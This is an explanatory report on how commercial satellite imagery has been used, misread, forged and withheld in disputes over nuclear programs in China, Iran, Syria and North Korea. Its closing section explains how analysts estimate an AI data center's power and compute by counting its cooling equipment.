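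The Georgetown professor Phillip Karber presented the high warhead numbers on 26 September, citing Chinese blog posts that gave the impression that the numbers came from inside China. In *The Sources of Karber's Sources*, Gregory Kulacki (2011) of the Union of Concerned Scientists traced them to a 1995 article by a pseudonymous author in The Trend, an anti-Communist magazine in Hong Kong. That article closely resembled a 1986 piece in a British naval journal by Bradley Hahn, an American officer. Both said that 34 percent of China's warheads were on strategic missiles, and their shares for bombs, tactical missiles and mines differed by no more than five percentage points. The Trend's sister magazine had counted 1,245 warheads up to 1985, and Hahn had counted 1,230 up to 1986.

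Kulacki concluded that the numbers probably came from Hahn, much of whose information was known to be wrong. The several Chinese sources that readers thought they had seen probably all came from one American source. The finding came ten weeks after Karber's talk and required trips to libraries in Hong Kong and California. By then, headlines about 3,000 warheads had appeared, and Kristensen expected people to remember those.

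### A bad tip about Tehran

In early 2015, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, the exile group that had announced Natanz in 2002, said that Iran had been enriching uranium since 2008 deep under a site in Tehran, which the group called Lavizan-3. Officially, a company named Matiran made passports and identity cards there. The group supplied satellite images and a photograph of a heavy door, supposedly lined with lead to stop radiation.

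Phillip Baxter, a doctoral student, checked the claim within days, and Arms Control Wonk's *Background on False Lavizan-3 Story* (2015) reports his results. The site had no electrical substation or high-voltage line. Winter images showed no melted snow above the supposed halls, although air from an underground plant would warm the ground. Baxter looked at more than a dozen images taken over ten years and never saw a motor vehicle on the grounds. The earth above the alleged plant had not been disturbed since 2004. The lead lining would have been unnecessary, since a couple of sheets of paper would stop the alpha particles that uranium gives off.

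Lewis traced the door to a company that sells safes. The full photograph showed windows, so the door wasn't underground, and he matched the building to the company's warehouse. He and Krüger also found a recent visitor to the Matiran site, who said that it made identification documents, as Iran claimed.

38 North had misjudged Kangson because it didn't see equipment that may have been indoors. The pit for a large underground hall is much harder to hide, and Lewis found no sign of one at the Matiran site in images from 2004 to 2008. He thought the images only cast serious doubt on the claim, and evidence from the door and the visitor settled it.

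The same exile group announced another secret site in May 2025, just before talks between Iran and the United States. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, mocked the "Very Scary Satellite Images," according to Iran International's *Iran calls report on alleged secret nuclear weapons site politically motivated* (2025). The group had been wrong before, which made its new claim easier for him to dismiss.

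### How often are analysts wrong?

None of the accounts of these cases gives an overall error rate. *Growth of commercial satellite imagery analysis raises ethical challenges*, a December 2019 article by Puccioni and Ashdown in Jane's Intelligence Review, doesn't give one either, but it lists several reasons to expect mistakes. Government analysts train for months and normally need a second analyst to approve their work. Many outside analysts have neither the training nor a qualified reviewer, and some face no consequences for publishing an error. Former government analysts could sometimes correct these errors but are bound by secrecy agreements.

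A list of known mistakes isn't enough to calculate the error rate, because nobody knows how many other findings are wrong. Suppose analysts have published 200 findings about secret sites, and inspectors or reporters have settled 20 of them and found 5 to be false. The error rate could be anywhere from 2.5 percent, if the other 180 are all true, to 92.5 percent, if they are all false. Dividing 5 by 20 gives 25 percent, which is a fair estimate only if the 20 were typical. They probably weren't, because people check claims that are famous or look doubtful, and some governments never let anyone in.

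To measure accuracy properly, analysts would need to attach a probability to each finding when they publish it, and someone else would need to score a random sample once the truth is known. Learning the truth took years for sites like Kangson, and it may never happen for Taleghan 2.

In each known error, the buildings existed where the analysts said they did, but the analysts were wrong about what the buildings were for or how many weapons they implied. That is some reason to trust outside analysts more on whether a site exists than on its purpose, though a handful of cases can't show how much more. Access to official information does not reliably prevent such errors either. IAEA experts who had it held on to the Al-Hasakah theory longer than the public did.

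### Forged images

All of those errors involved genuine images. After a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, Russia's defense ministry showed satellite images of Ukrainian missile launchers that it said were within range that day. Puccioni and Ashdown report that the investigative journalism group Bellingcat later determined that the images predated 17 July and that the ministry had altered them.

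Faking a satellite image no longer takes a government's resources, because anyone can take a real picture from an online map and have an AI tool add smoke or rubble. DW's *Fact check* (29 March 2026) says that such fakes appeared during the tensions between India and Pakistan in 2025 and became far more common in the war that began in Iran in February 2026. For example, the Tehran Times, an English-language newspaper linked to the Iranian state, posted "before" and "after" images of an American radar in Qatar that it said an Iranian drone had destroyed. The post had more than 950,000 views.

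The "before" image was genuine, but it showed a US naval base in Bahrain. It matched a Google Earth picture of 10 February 2025, including the position of every vehicle. In the "after" image, buildings had changed shape. AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* (2026) adds that the "after" image contained structures missing from the "before" image, and that Google's detection software found the invisible watermark that Google's AI tools leave in their output. Such a watermark is useful evidence when present, but a forger can use a tool that doesn't add one.

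A forged image is harder to pass off when a second supplier has photographed the same site. If Planet and the European company Airbus photograph a base a day apart, the roads and the corners of buildings must line up, and a crater in one picture should be in the other unless someone has filled it. Analysts can also check the shadows, because they can calculate the height of the sun for any place, date and hour. A storage tank 12 meters high casts a shadow of 12 meters when the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon and about 21 meters when it is at 30 degrees. A forger would have to get every shadow right and match images that he doesn't control and that may not be on sale yet.

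In the Bahrain case, the New York Times had published genuine images from Planet and Airbus. Iran had hit the base, and DW found the real and fake pictures similar enough to be easily confused at first glance. In April, Full Fact's *Fake photo of damaged US base in Kuwait shared online* used the same kind of comparison and found that a widely shared picture of a wrecked base matched none of the American bases in Kuwait.

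The method is weaker for things that move. A second image taken the next day can show that a building is still standing, but not where a missile launcher was the day before. The method also depends on the buyer knowing who the supplier is. During the war, someone on X impersonated MizarVision, a Shanghai company that analyzes satellite images, and posted a picture of burning oil facilities in Qatar with the company's logo. DW found that the smoke plumes were copies of one another. The real MizarVision posts only on Chinese platforms and had already warned that any account in its name on X was fake.

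### Withheld images

Checking one supplier against another also fails when the suppliers stop selling. American companies need a government license to operate satellites that take sharp images, and the law lets the government restrict those images on grounds of national security or foreign policy, according to Kurdistan24's *Planet Labs Halts High-Resolution Middle East Imagery Amid Ongoing Conflict* (2026). The industry calls this "shutter control." The government may not need to use this power, since it is also the companies' most important customer.

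On 23 June 2021 someone attacked an Iranian centrifuge workshop at Karaj. Nearly a month later Maxar, the American company now called Vantor, had released no sharp image of it, though the year before it had supplied pictures of damage at Natanz within several days. The Jerusalem Post's *Is satellite footage of attacked Iran facility being blocked?* (2021) raised the possibility that Washington, which was then seeking a nuclear deal with Iran, had quietly asked Maxar to hold back images. Maxar did not answer the newspaper, and people in the industry warned that technical problems could also explain the delay. Nobody has shown that the company withheld anything.

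The case shows what analysts lose without sharp images. On 27 June David Albright told the newspaper that coarse images showed damage to a corner of one building, but hours later he called them inconclusive. Two days later, more coarse images seemed to show damage at one end of a building used to make centrifuge parts. By mid-July the roof was back on, so analysts could no longer see inside. An Airbus image suggested that there might have been a fire. Iran first said the attack had failed, then said it had damaged only the roof.

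Early in the 2026 war with Iran, Planet openly restricted its images of the Middle East, delaying them first by four days and then by two weeks. On 4 April it told customers that it would withhold them indefinitely, including everything since 9 March, and would release individual images only for urgent needs or in the public interest. Shakil (2026), in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*, reports that Planet said the government had asked all suppliers to do this. Vantor said that nobody had contacted it, but it was already limiting who could buy images of areas where American forces were operating. A month earlier, a Vantor executive had said in the company's *When Events Can Be Seen from Space* (2026) that widely available images make it "much harder to obscure what is actually happening."

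The government asked for the restriction but did not order it, as KeepTrack (2026) points out, so no court or regulator had to examine its reasons. The official reason was that Iran could use the images to attack American troops. Planet's pictures had also revealed the extent of a strike on an Iranian school. *'It probably will start a precedent'* quotes Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a space security nonprofit, as saying that the policy seemed "to impact the American public's ability to understand what's happening" and not the battlefield. She thought it was the first restriction on so large a region.

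Both motives could be real. Fresh images of a base would help Iran aim, and older ones would show it which strikes had missed. But the researcher Ollie Ballinger, quoted in Internazionale's *Se si spengono i satelliti* (2026), notes that Iran can get pictures from Chinese satellites. Closing the American archives may slow Iran down, but it probably hinders journalists and academics more. Internazionale also reports that images from the war's first days showed worse damage to American bases than the Trump administration admitted.

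In early July Planet restored access to about 250,000 images taken since 9 March, more than 2,000 for each day of the blackout. The images showed damage to nearly 800 military sites in Iran, according to Кенер's *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* (2026). In November the New York Times reported new American demands on satellite companies, according to Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026). By the end of that month Planet's limits, imposed at Washington's request, also affected Gaza and southern Lebanon, according to Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026).

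Analysts could still use free images from Europe's Sentinel satellites, whose radar can reveal destroyed buildings, and some sharp images stayed on sale. An Associated Press investigation counted more than 115 Iranian strikes on 26 sites, and Ynetnews' *First the radars, then the rest* (2026) illustrated it with a picture from Airbus. But a European supplier can also come under pressure, and Iran's enemies might not believe a Chinese one. When commercial images disappear, governments with their own satellites lose little except pictures that each knows the other has seen.

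### Rules for analysts

Analysts themselves sometimes have good reasons to hold back an image. In March 2011, Jane's received satellite pictures of the Fukushima nuclear plant and concluded that all the reactors were damaged, while the Japanese government was admitting damage to only two. With a deadline close, Jane's editors had to weigh the public's right to know against the risk of panic during an evacuation. Puccioni and Ashdown don't say what Jane's decided.

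Publishing evidence can also lead a country to hide it. In 2013 North Korea tried to hide a pipe that discharged hot water from its Yongbyon reactor after Western media reported that images showed the discharge, much as Iran later put roofs over damaged buildings at Natanz and Isfahan. But in April 2009 North Korea launched a rocket during the few minutes when one of the world's only high-resolution commercial satellites was overhead, possibly because it wanted the pictures published.

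Intelligence agencies have long-standing procedures for such decisions, but independent analysts had no agreed code of ethics in 2019, when two foundations brought them together with satellite companies and journalists in Boulder, Colorado. The participants discussed formal accreditation, a professional association for peer review and a university curriculum. A university would have to decide whether to teach foreign students a skill with obvious military uses. Subramaniam Vincent, the journalism ethicist who led the discussions, said afterward that "it may or may not be possible to draw up a code of ethics" until the analysts had more experience.

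## Did governments accept the evidence?

Even accurate public evidence may not persuade the accused government. Iran accepted part of what outsiders said about Natanz. Syria, which the United States accused of building a secret reactor, conceded much less, and the governments on the IAEA's board split over the accusation.

### What Iran conceded

In December 2002, the month the pictures of Natanz and Arak came out, the US State Department called the two sites "clandestine." Iran did not deny that they existed. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, Iran replied that it was developing nuclear power lawfully as a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had fully informed the IAEA, which would soon visit.

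Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, had asked Iran about Natanz three months before the Institute for Science and International Security published its picture. At the agency's annual conference in September 2002, he asked Iran's vice president to confirm whether the country was building a large underground nuclear facility there, and the vice president agreed to a visit, according to Daily Alert's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), a summary of the agency's report.

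Iran and its accusers also disagreed about whether it had broken a commitment. On 6 June 2003 ElBaradei reported that Iran "has failed to meet its obligations" under its safeguards agreement, according to extracts in the Arms Control Association's *Iran Failed to Comply With Nuclear NPT, IAEA Reports*. He meant that Iran had not properly reported some of its nuclear material, what it had done with that material, or the facilities that handled it. Iran did not yet have to declare the halls in the picture, so the official finding of a breach was based on how it had accounted for its uranium.

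The IAEA's board of 35 governments urged Iran to remedy its failures and accept the additional protocol, the Arms Control Association reported, and Washington welcomed the statement. But Malaysia, speaking for the non-aligned countries, praised Iran's cooperation with inspectors, and Iran's envoy, Ali Salehi, said that his country had met all its obligations under the treaty. In June 2024, Iran again denied that it had ever failed to declare a location as required.

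### From a picture to an official finding

The IAEA set up its own satellite imagery unit in 2001, so it can buy and interpret images without relying on those a member state chooses to show it. Pabian writes that the unit combines them with other open sources and with information from third parties. According to *Detection via Persistence*, by Haddal, Ohlinger and colleagues, analysts mainly use the images to check that a state's declarations are correct and complete, and to help inspectors prepare for visits. If a state declares a warehouse and an image shows a cooling tower beside it, for example, the agency has a reason to ask for an explanation and then for access.

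Inspectors can then collect evidence that no camera records. At Natanz they took samples from chemical traps in the pilot enrichment plant. According to the IAEA (2003), the agency told Iran on 11 June 2003 that the samples contained particles of highly enriched uranium, which did not match what Iran had declared. Particles can travel on secondhand equipment, so they did not prove that Iran had enriched uranium to that level, but they showed that its account was incomplete or wrong, and Iran had to explain them. On 12 September the IAEA's board adopted *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), a resolution that recalled both ElBaradei's concern about the failures and Iran's recent promises of full compliance.

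Iran's admission and the visit therefore did more than the picture to produce agreement about Natanz. But outsiders have little evidence besides pictures when a state keeps inspectors out.

More frequent pictures don't remove the need for a visit. Haddal and colleagues, from Sandia National Laboratories and the satellite company BlackSky, ordered 33 images of an industrial plant under construction over two weeks in May 2018. They received 26, including six taken within 25 hours. These images showed what people did at the site much better than why they did it. The researchers could follow cranes and trucks, and could tell that vehicles dropped workers off and picked them up during the day. But they could not tell whether a group of small buildings served as offices, a canteen, a medical post or storage. A longer series might have narrowed this down.

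### A bombed building in Syria

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour, also known as Al Kibar, in eastern Syria. American intelligence said it was an unfinished reactor of North Korean design, intended to make plutonium for weapons. Syria called it a military site with no nuclear purpose. In November 2008 the Federation of American Scientists' *Commercial Satellite Imagery Sheds Light Here and There* drew attention to a newly released commercial picture of the site. A satellite had taken it on 23 November 2007, about two and a half months after the strike, too late to show the building.

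The IAEA began to investigate in June 2008, and Syria let its inspectors visit that month but then refused them further access to the site and to related places. The agency therefore had to judge a destroyed building from one late visit and other people's evidence. Hibbs (2011), the journalist who had reported on the discovery of Natanz, describes how Yukiya Amano, ElBaradei's successor, made that judgment. Amano first weighed the American intelligence and then found public information that seemed to support it, including some unclassified French satellite radar data, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2011).

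The radar data were useful because delegations could, in principle, examine them without trusting Washington. But they supported a case that American intelligence had already made, so they weren't a wholly separate discovery. Searching for data that fit a theory can also go wrong, as it did with the spinning mill at Al-Hasakah.

In May 2011 Amano told the board that the building was "very likely" a reactor. The board repeated those words in its resolution (IAEA, 2011) and added that Syria should have declared the building. It also acknowledged a "loss of information." Israel's bombs had destroyed much of the evidence that could have settled the building's purpose, and Syria refused to let inspectors look for the rest.

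The board found Syria in breach for not declaring the reactor and for not giving the agency its design before construction began, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN*. Iran had also built in secret at Natanz, but this did not count as a breach because Iran had refused to accept the rule on early reporting.

### Seventeen votes

On 9 June 2011 the IAEA board voted to report Syria to the UN Security Council. Diplomats gave reporters the result, as in AFP's *IAEA reports Syria to UN over nuke allegations* (2011).

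| Vote | Number | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| For | 17 | Included the United States, Britain and France |
| Against | 6 | Azerbaijan, China, Ecuador, Pakistan, Russia, Venezuela |
| Abstained | 11 | Argentina, Brazil, Chile, India, Jordan, Kenya, Niger, Peru, South Africa, Tunisia, Ukraine |
| Absent | 1 | Mongolia |

Of the 23 governments that took a side, 17 voted for the resolution, a margin of nearly three to one. Arms Control Wonk (2011) pointed out that those 17 were fewer than half of the board's members. The resolution passed because abstentions did not count against it.

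The split does not show how many governments believed the evidence, because some voted for reasons that had little to do with the building. Some delegations from non-aligned countries did object to the evidence itself, since it showed only that the building was "very likely" a reactor. Arms Control Wonk described the no votes from Russia and China as unsurprising, since NATO was then fighting Muammar Qaddafi's government in Libya and neither country wanted to help the West against another Arab ruler. The United States had introduced the resolution while criticizing Syria's crackdown on protesters. A government could have been sure that the building was a reactor and still have voted against sending the case to the Security Council, where Russia and China could veto any action.

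Syria did not change its account. Its envoy called the vote "regrettable" but suggested that his country would not retaliate, according to Antara News, an Indonesian agency. Nobody disputed that there had been a building or that Israel had destroyed it. But Syria denied the official finding that the building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor, and half the board declined to act on it.

Natanz and Dair Alzour are only two cases, and they differ in more than whether inspectors got in. Iran's plant was intact, and Iran could claim a civilian use for it. Syria had no such explanation for a secret reactor, so an honest answer would have been far more damaging. Access probably mattered a great deal, but a government's willingness to give it also depends on what it has to hide.

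### Pictures at home

Governments also have to deal with voters, who may see pictures that contradict their leaders' claims. After meeting Kim Jong Un in 2018, Donald Trump announced that North Korea was no longer a nuclear threat. Within months, analysts used commercial images to identify thirteen hidden missile bases there. After a second summit failed in February 2019, new pictures showed North Korea rebuilding a missile site it had partly dismantled, and even Trump acknowledged that its arsenal had grown.

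That account opens *Private Eyes in the Sky* (Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos, 2021), which tests how such pictures affect public opinion. The study ran two experiments in surveys of 2,067 Americans in January 2020. *Information Disclosure*, a set of lecture slides by Lin-Greenberg, describes the first. Respondents read that the president had announced that a rival was speeding up its nuclear weapons work and preparing to test a missile that could reach the United States. Some then read that the CIA, the satellite company Planet Labs or the Brookings Institution, a think tank, had released images that either confirmed or contradicted the president's claim. The second experiment concerned pictures that revealed something no government had acknowledged.

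Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos found that commercial images shift opinion and, depending on what they show, can strengthen or weaken the effect of similar information from the government. Respondents rated American intelligence as the most capable source, at 3.77 out of 5, compared with 3.29 for a commercial firm. But they also rated it the most politicized, at 3.16 out of 4, compared with 2.89 for the firm.

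These results apply to Americans reading about an invented crisis. The sample had too few Hispanic and higher-income people and too many veterans, and survey respondents don't face the arguments a government would make against a real picture. The experiments also can't show what Iranian or Russian citizens would believe, let alone their governments. They do support the narrower point that a democratic leader can suffer politically for contradicting a publicly available picture.

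Some leaders still contradict the images. During the 2026 war with Iran, several news organizations used commercial images to show that the United States had probably carried out a strike on an elementary school that killed 175 people. The Pentagon at first disputed this, according to the journalist Alex Pasternack. Trump denied American involvement, and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that "open source is not the place to determine what did or did not happen," as GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reported. Washington had welcomed the same kind of evidence when it concerned Iran.

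### Keeping another country's secret

Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018) that exposing violations can weaken a treaty in two ways. If governments learn that many others are cheating, they expect less disgrace from cheating too. If they learn that a neighbor is building a bomb, they may want one for protection.

Their game has three players: a state that may cheat, a neighbor that can't tell whether it has cheated, and a well-informed enforcer that can publish the proof or keep quiet. In an invented example, the neighbor values each country that keeps the rules, including itself, at 10. Having its own bomb is worth 6 to the neighbor, plus another 8 if the first state has one, because the neighbor can then defend itself.

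- If the neighbor knows that the first state is clean, keeping the rules is worth 20 and building a bomb is worth 16. It keeps the rules.
- If it knows that the first state has a bomb, keeping the rules is worth 10 and building is worth 14. It builds.
- If the enforcer has said nothing, the neighbor must guess. With these numbers, it keeps the rules as long as it thinks a hidden bomb is less than 50 percent likely.

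If an enforcer can make a cheating state give up its bomb program, it should publish the proof, because the state's neighbor then has nothing to fear. If it can't, it should stay silent, because publishing would only lead the neighbor to build a bomb too. But once other countries learn that the enforcer keeps such secrets, its silence reassures them less. If they come to think a hidden bomb is more than 50 percent likely, they build their own even when the state they suspect is innocent.

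Carnegie and Carson then looked at 13 secret nuclear programs from the late 1960s on. They used declassified American documents to work out what officials in Washington expected. The table shows how the two classified each program.

| | Others unlikely to follow | Others likely to follow |
|---|---|---|
| **Likely to give in to pressure** | Algeria, Libya | North Korea, Iraq after 1990, Taiwan, South Korea |
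| **Unlikely to give in** | Brazil, Argentina | Israel, India, Pakistan, Iraq before 1990, South Africa |

The United States played down the five programs in the bottom right corner and shared what it knew about the other eight, as the theory predicts. The best-documented case is Israel. By 1969 Washington had concluded that Israel had a weapon and would not give it up. Henry Kissinger, then Richard Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that summer that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself." American officials feared that Arab states would seek the bomb or a Soviet nuclear guarantee, and that other countries would be less willing to join the new treaty. In September 1969 Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, agreed to keep Israel's status quiet.

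The documents are good evidence of what American officials believed, but weaker evidence that the officials were right. The New York Times reported in 1970 that the United States assumed Israel had the bomb or its parts, but Egypt never built one. Defenders of the theory can reply that a leak is not an official announcement, and that Nixon wanted this ambiguity.

The study's definition of "publicity" is also broad, covering private briefings to other governments and officially authorized leaks. In South Korea's case, the United States quietly consulted nuclear suppliers, leaked information to newspapers, and threatened to withhold loans and $225 million a year in military aid. South Korea suspended its program in December 1976, but the threats might have worked without the leaks.

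Carnegie and Carson left out Iran, because its case was still open, and Syria, because the United States had no information advantage there. They therefore did not test their theory on the two best-known disputes over satellite pictures. They foresaw that governments could lose the choice of whether to keep such intelligence secret as technology improved, and commercial satellites have largely taken that choice away. A president who wanted to keep a friendly country's reactor secret, as Nixon did, would now need the cooperation of every company that could photograph it.

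Governments that don't want to publish their intelligence can share it confidentially with the IAEA. Carnegie and Carson found in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019) that when the agency became better at protecting the intelligence it received, governments shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. Other things changed over the same period, such as the agency's powers after the 1991 Gulf War, so better secrecy may not be the only cause. Secrecy also makes shared facts harder to establish, because evidence that only the agency has seen can't persuade a government that distrusts the agency.

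### When a monitor can also attack

A state with nothing to hide may still refuse inspectors if it fears they will help an enemy. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this problem explains most failures of arms control. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating but not so much that the other side would do better to attack.

A simplified version of their argument, again with invented numbers, shows how the two requirements can clash. Suppose a state that tries to cheat has a 10 percent chance of getting a weapon worth 50 to it, and the attempt costs 1, so cheating is worth 4 on average. The other side gives the state a reward worth 10 for complying and withdraws it if the state gets the weapon or is caught trying. The state will comply if cheating would lose it the reward at least 40 percent of the time, which requires the monitor to catch at least a third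 of the attempts that fail.

For the monitor, keeping the deal is worth 30. Attacking would be worth 25 if the monitor could catch 20 percent of failed attempts, and each further 10 points of detection adds 5, because the same inspections show it where to strike. Once detection passes 30 percent, the monitor would rather attack. The deal needs at least 33 percent detection, so no level of monitoring works. If each 10 points added only 2, any level from 33 to 45 percent would work.

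Coe and Vaynman find this clash in three periods. They argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections in the 1990s because Saddam Hussein believed the United States would use them to overthrow him. The inspections could therefore never prove that his weapons programs had ended, and the doubt contributed to the 2003 war. Iraq may also have obstructed inspections because it expected the United States to keep sanctions in place whatever Iraq did, which left it little to gain from opening up.

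Between the world wars, Britain feared that inspectors would discover its military weaknesses, while France would not trust Germany without them. The most successful agreement covered large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, most agreements between the superpowers covered only weapons that each could monitor from outside the other's territory.

This is an argument for satellites, which don't need a state's permission to observe it. Rivals have found it easier to agree on things they could see without permission. It also fits Iran's refusal to let inspectors return while the American military threat lasts, although Iran might instead be refusing because it has something to hide, and the refusal alone can't show which. Satellites don't fully avoid the problem, since a picture that reassures one reader can give another the coordinates of a target.

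### What exposure changed

Albright and colleagues claim that public pictures help, and the best evidence for this is that the pictures let governments discuss things they would otherwise have to keep secret. In 2021 analysts at the Federation of American Scientists found more than 100 suspected missile silos in western China. Days later US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear arsenal, all but confirmed the finding. Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos, in Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program*, think the command probably knew already and could now say so without revealing what its own satellites can do. Dair Alzour is a second example, because public data gave Amano something to compare with the American claims. In both cases the picture was a second source that skeptics could examine, which is useful even when it shows the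 secret services nothing new.

There is a serious case that exposure also does harm. The Stanley Center (2020) found that some analysts worried that publishing a flaw in a secret plant could help its owner fix it. In 2006 American intelligence documented Iraqi insurgents using Google Earth to plan rocket attacks on American forces. Exposure also gives leaders less time to settle a dispute quietly. John F. Kennedy could keep the first days of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis secret because only his government had the photographs. If voters had seen the missiles when he did, he might have felt more pressure to strike. The gravest harm would be the one Carnegie and Carson describe, in which neighbors arm in response to bad news, but nobody has shown that a commercial picture has caused this.

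Concealment is the effect most clearly caused by open-source reports. North Korea tried to hide its hot-water pipe after reports about it, and governments now know that covering a site is easier than explaining it. Other effects are much harder to trace. The IAEA was already asking about Natanz before the satellite image appeared, and it referred Iran to the Security Council only in 2006, after three years of inspections had found more problems. The sanctions that followed had many causes, among them the uranium particles and Iran's own decisions.

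Public images may have influenced air strikes less than any other government response. Israel used its own intelligence to bomb Dair Alzour before outside analysts had drawn attention to the site. Israel and the United States attacked Iran's enrichment plants in 2025, more than 22 years after the Natanz picture, and both have better satellites than any analyst can hire. Public images may have made the attacks easier to defend at home. Determining whether the images also made the attacks more likely would require records showing what the two governments would have done without them.

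## What can satellites measure at an AI data center?

Independent analysts of nuclear programs had to search for a few buildings that governments wanted to keep hidden. The largest AI data centers are easier to find because they are enormous and companies usually announce them. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, measured OpenAI's Stargate campus at Abilene, Texas, by tracing the cleared land on free Sentinel-2 images. Its measurement of about 3.5 square kilometers matches the 875 acres that a real estate news company reported. The eight planned computer buildings alone would cover more than five times the area of the two main halls at Natanz.

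A rival government would care more about the site's compute, the processing capacity of its specialized AI chips, than about its area. Satellites cannot image the chips, so analysts count the machines that cool the buildings, work out how much heat those machines can remove, and estimate from that how much electricity the computers can use. They then infer how many chips of a likely type would use that much electricity.

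### Why AI training needs so much room

Training an AI model means adjusting its internal settings through a very large number of calculations. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, training xAI's Grok 4 required about 500 trillion trillion operations, which would take a 2024 tablet computer about 400,000 years. The compute used to train leading models has been growing about fivefold a year.

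Analysts often express compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's performance. Grok 4's training used about 100,000 H100-equivalents. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a training run two years later would need about 2.5 million, unless companies let runs last longer.

The chips in a training run split the calculation and constantly exchange results, so engineers pack them close together. A standard Nvidia cabinet, a little over two meters tall, holds 72 chips and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a cabinet in an ordinary data center. Almost all of that electricity turns into heat, so a thousand cabinets give off about 100 megawatts. Air can't carry away heat that concentrated. Instead, liquid flows through metal plates attached to the chips and passes the heat to water, which takes it out of the computer rooms. The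 operator can then evaporate some water in a cooling tower, or use an air-cooled chiller, which works like a refrigerator and blows outside air over its coils. Either way, the site needs rows of fans in the open air.

A company could train a model across several linked sites instead of one, which would let it use spare power in different places but would add connections that can fail. When Epoch AI launched its database of data centers in November 2025, it expected single-site training to remain the norm for two years, though it called this far from clear. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI also found that the record for compute has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But companies also use these sites to answer users' requests, so the records don't prove that each new model trains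 in one place.

### Telling a data center from a warehouse

Data centers and warehouses look alike from above because both are large buildings with flat, pale roofs. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes looking for a combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and an electrical substation. Many factories have a substation and hospitals have generators, but few other buildings have all three on the scale of an AI data center. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026), whose author had helped annotate Epoch AI's images, adds that a building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse.

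| Feature | How it looks from above | What can mislead an analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling towers | Blocks with a row of large round fans on top | Other cooling machines also have fans on top |
| Air-cooled chillers | Boxes with a grid of many small fans | Only the sharpest images show the fans separately |
| Backup generators | Rows of narrow boxes without fans, close to the hall | Their capacity may be well below the site's peak demand |
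| Substation | A gray lot with steel frames and transformers | It may serve a neighbor, and in China or the Gulf it may be indoors |

AI data centers have backup generators because a power outage would idle billions of dollars of equipment. Plans for one of the data centers that Amazon is building for Anthropic include 238 diesel generators, according to Epoch AI.

Most of these features show up at a resolution of 50 centimeters, but counting fans can require sharper images. At 30 centimeters, a cooling tower fan 5.5 meters across spans about 18 pixels. A chiller fan 90 centimeters across spans only three, and at 50 centimeters it would be a blur. The free Sentinel-2 images are too coarse to show fans, but they come every few days, so they are useful for dating when land was cleared, when a building was started and when its roof was completed.

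### Finding a site and dating it

Epoch AI usually starts with a tip, much as the analysts did at Natanz. Its researchers read company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media. For example, the New York Times alerted them to Amazon data centers in Mississippi, and they learned that some were in Madison County. They searched images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land with buildings that matched an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. Sometimes they find one site while searching for another, as when they were looking for part of a Meta data center in Ohio and came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby.

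Analysts might not have found these sites from images alone. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can reliably find large data centers without already knowing where they are, because the buildings look too generic. Tips are easier to get about data centers than they were about Iran's nuclear sites, because data center companies advertise to investors and customers. Much of this information would be lost if a government ordered its companies to stay silent.

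After locating a site, the researchers look for documents. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a data center in the United States normally needs an air quality permit, which lists the generators and their capacity. If a permit lists 60 generators of 3 megawatts each, the site can back up 180 megawatts. Its peak demand is no higher than that if the owner wants to keep everything running in a power cut. But some owners back up only part of a site, and this is increasingly common at the largest sites.

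The researchers also have to decide when a building starts operating. At a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, described in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, they looked for colored smears on the cooling fans. A satellite camera can record different colors at slightly different moments, so a turning fan leaves a colored smear and a still one doesn't. Smears on the fans of Building 1 in June 2025 suggested that it was running. In March 2026 water vapor hung over some of its towers but not over Building 4, which still had a crane above it. By May the fans on Building 4 had smears too and cars were parked in front, so the researchers counted it as operational.

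These are the same kinds of clues as steam and warm water at Yongbyon, with the same weakness. A turning fan shows that the cooling system is on, but the computers may be running at half their capacity or undergoing tests.

### From fans to megawatts

Cooling equipment is useful because analysts often have little other information about power, as Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI told 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. His colleagues collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found strong relationships between a machine's capacity and features an image can show: the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space of the unit. The resulting model gives a capacity for each machine. Epoch AI then uses two formulas:

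IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units) ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment can use. The equipment gives off most of the heat, but power supplies and lighting add some, so the calculation divides by an overhead factor slightly above one. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the capacity of the whole facility divided by its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, which run efficient sites, and 1.4 for others unless it has better evidence.

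If an image shows 40 chillers and the model's estimate is 2.5 megawatts of capacity each, together they can remove 100 megawatts of heat. Dividing by a cooling overhead of 1.1 gives about 91 megawatts of IT power. Multiplying that by a peak PUE of 1.4 shows that the whole facility can use about 127 megawatts.

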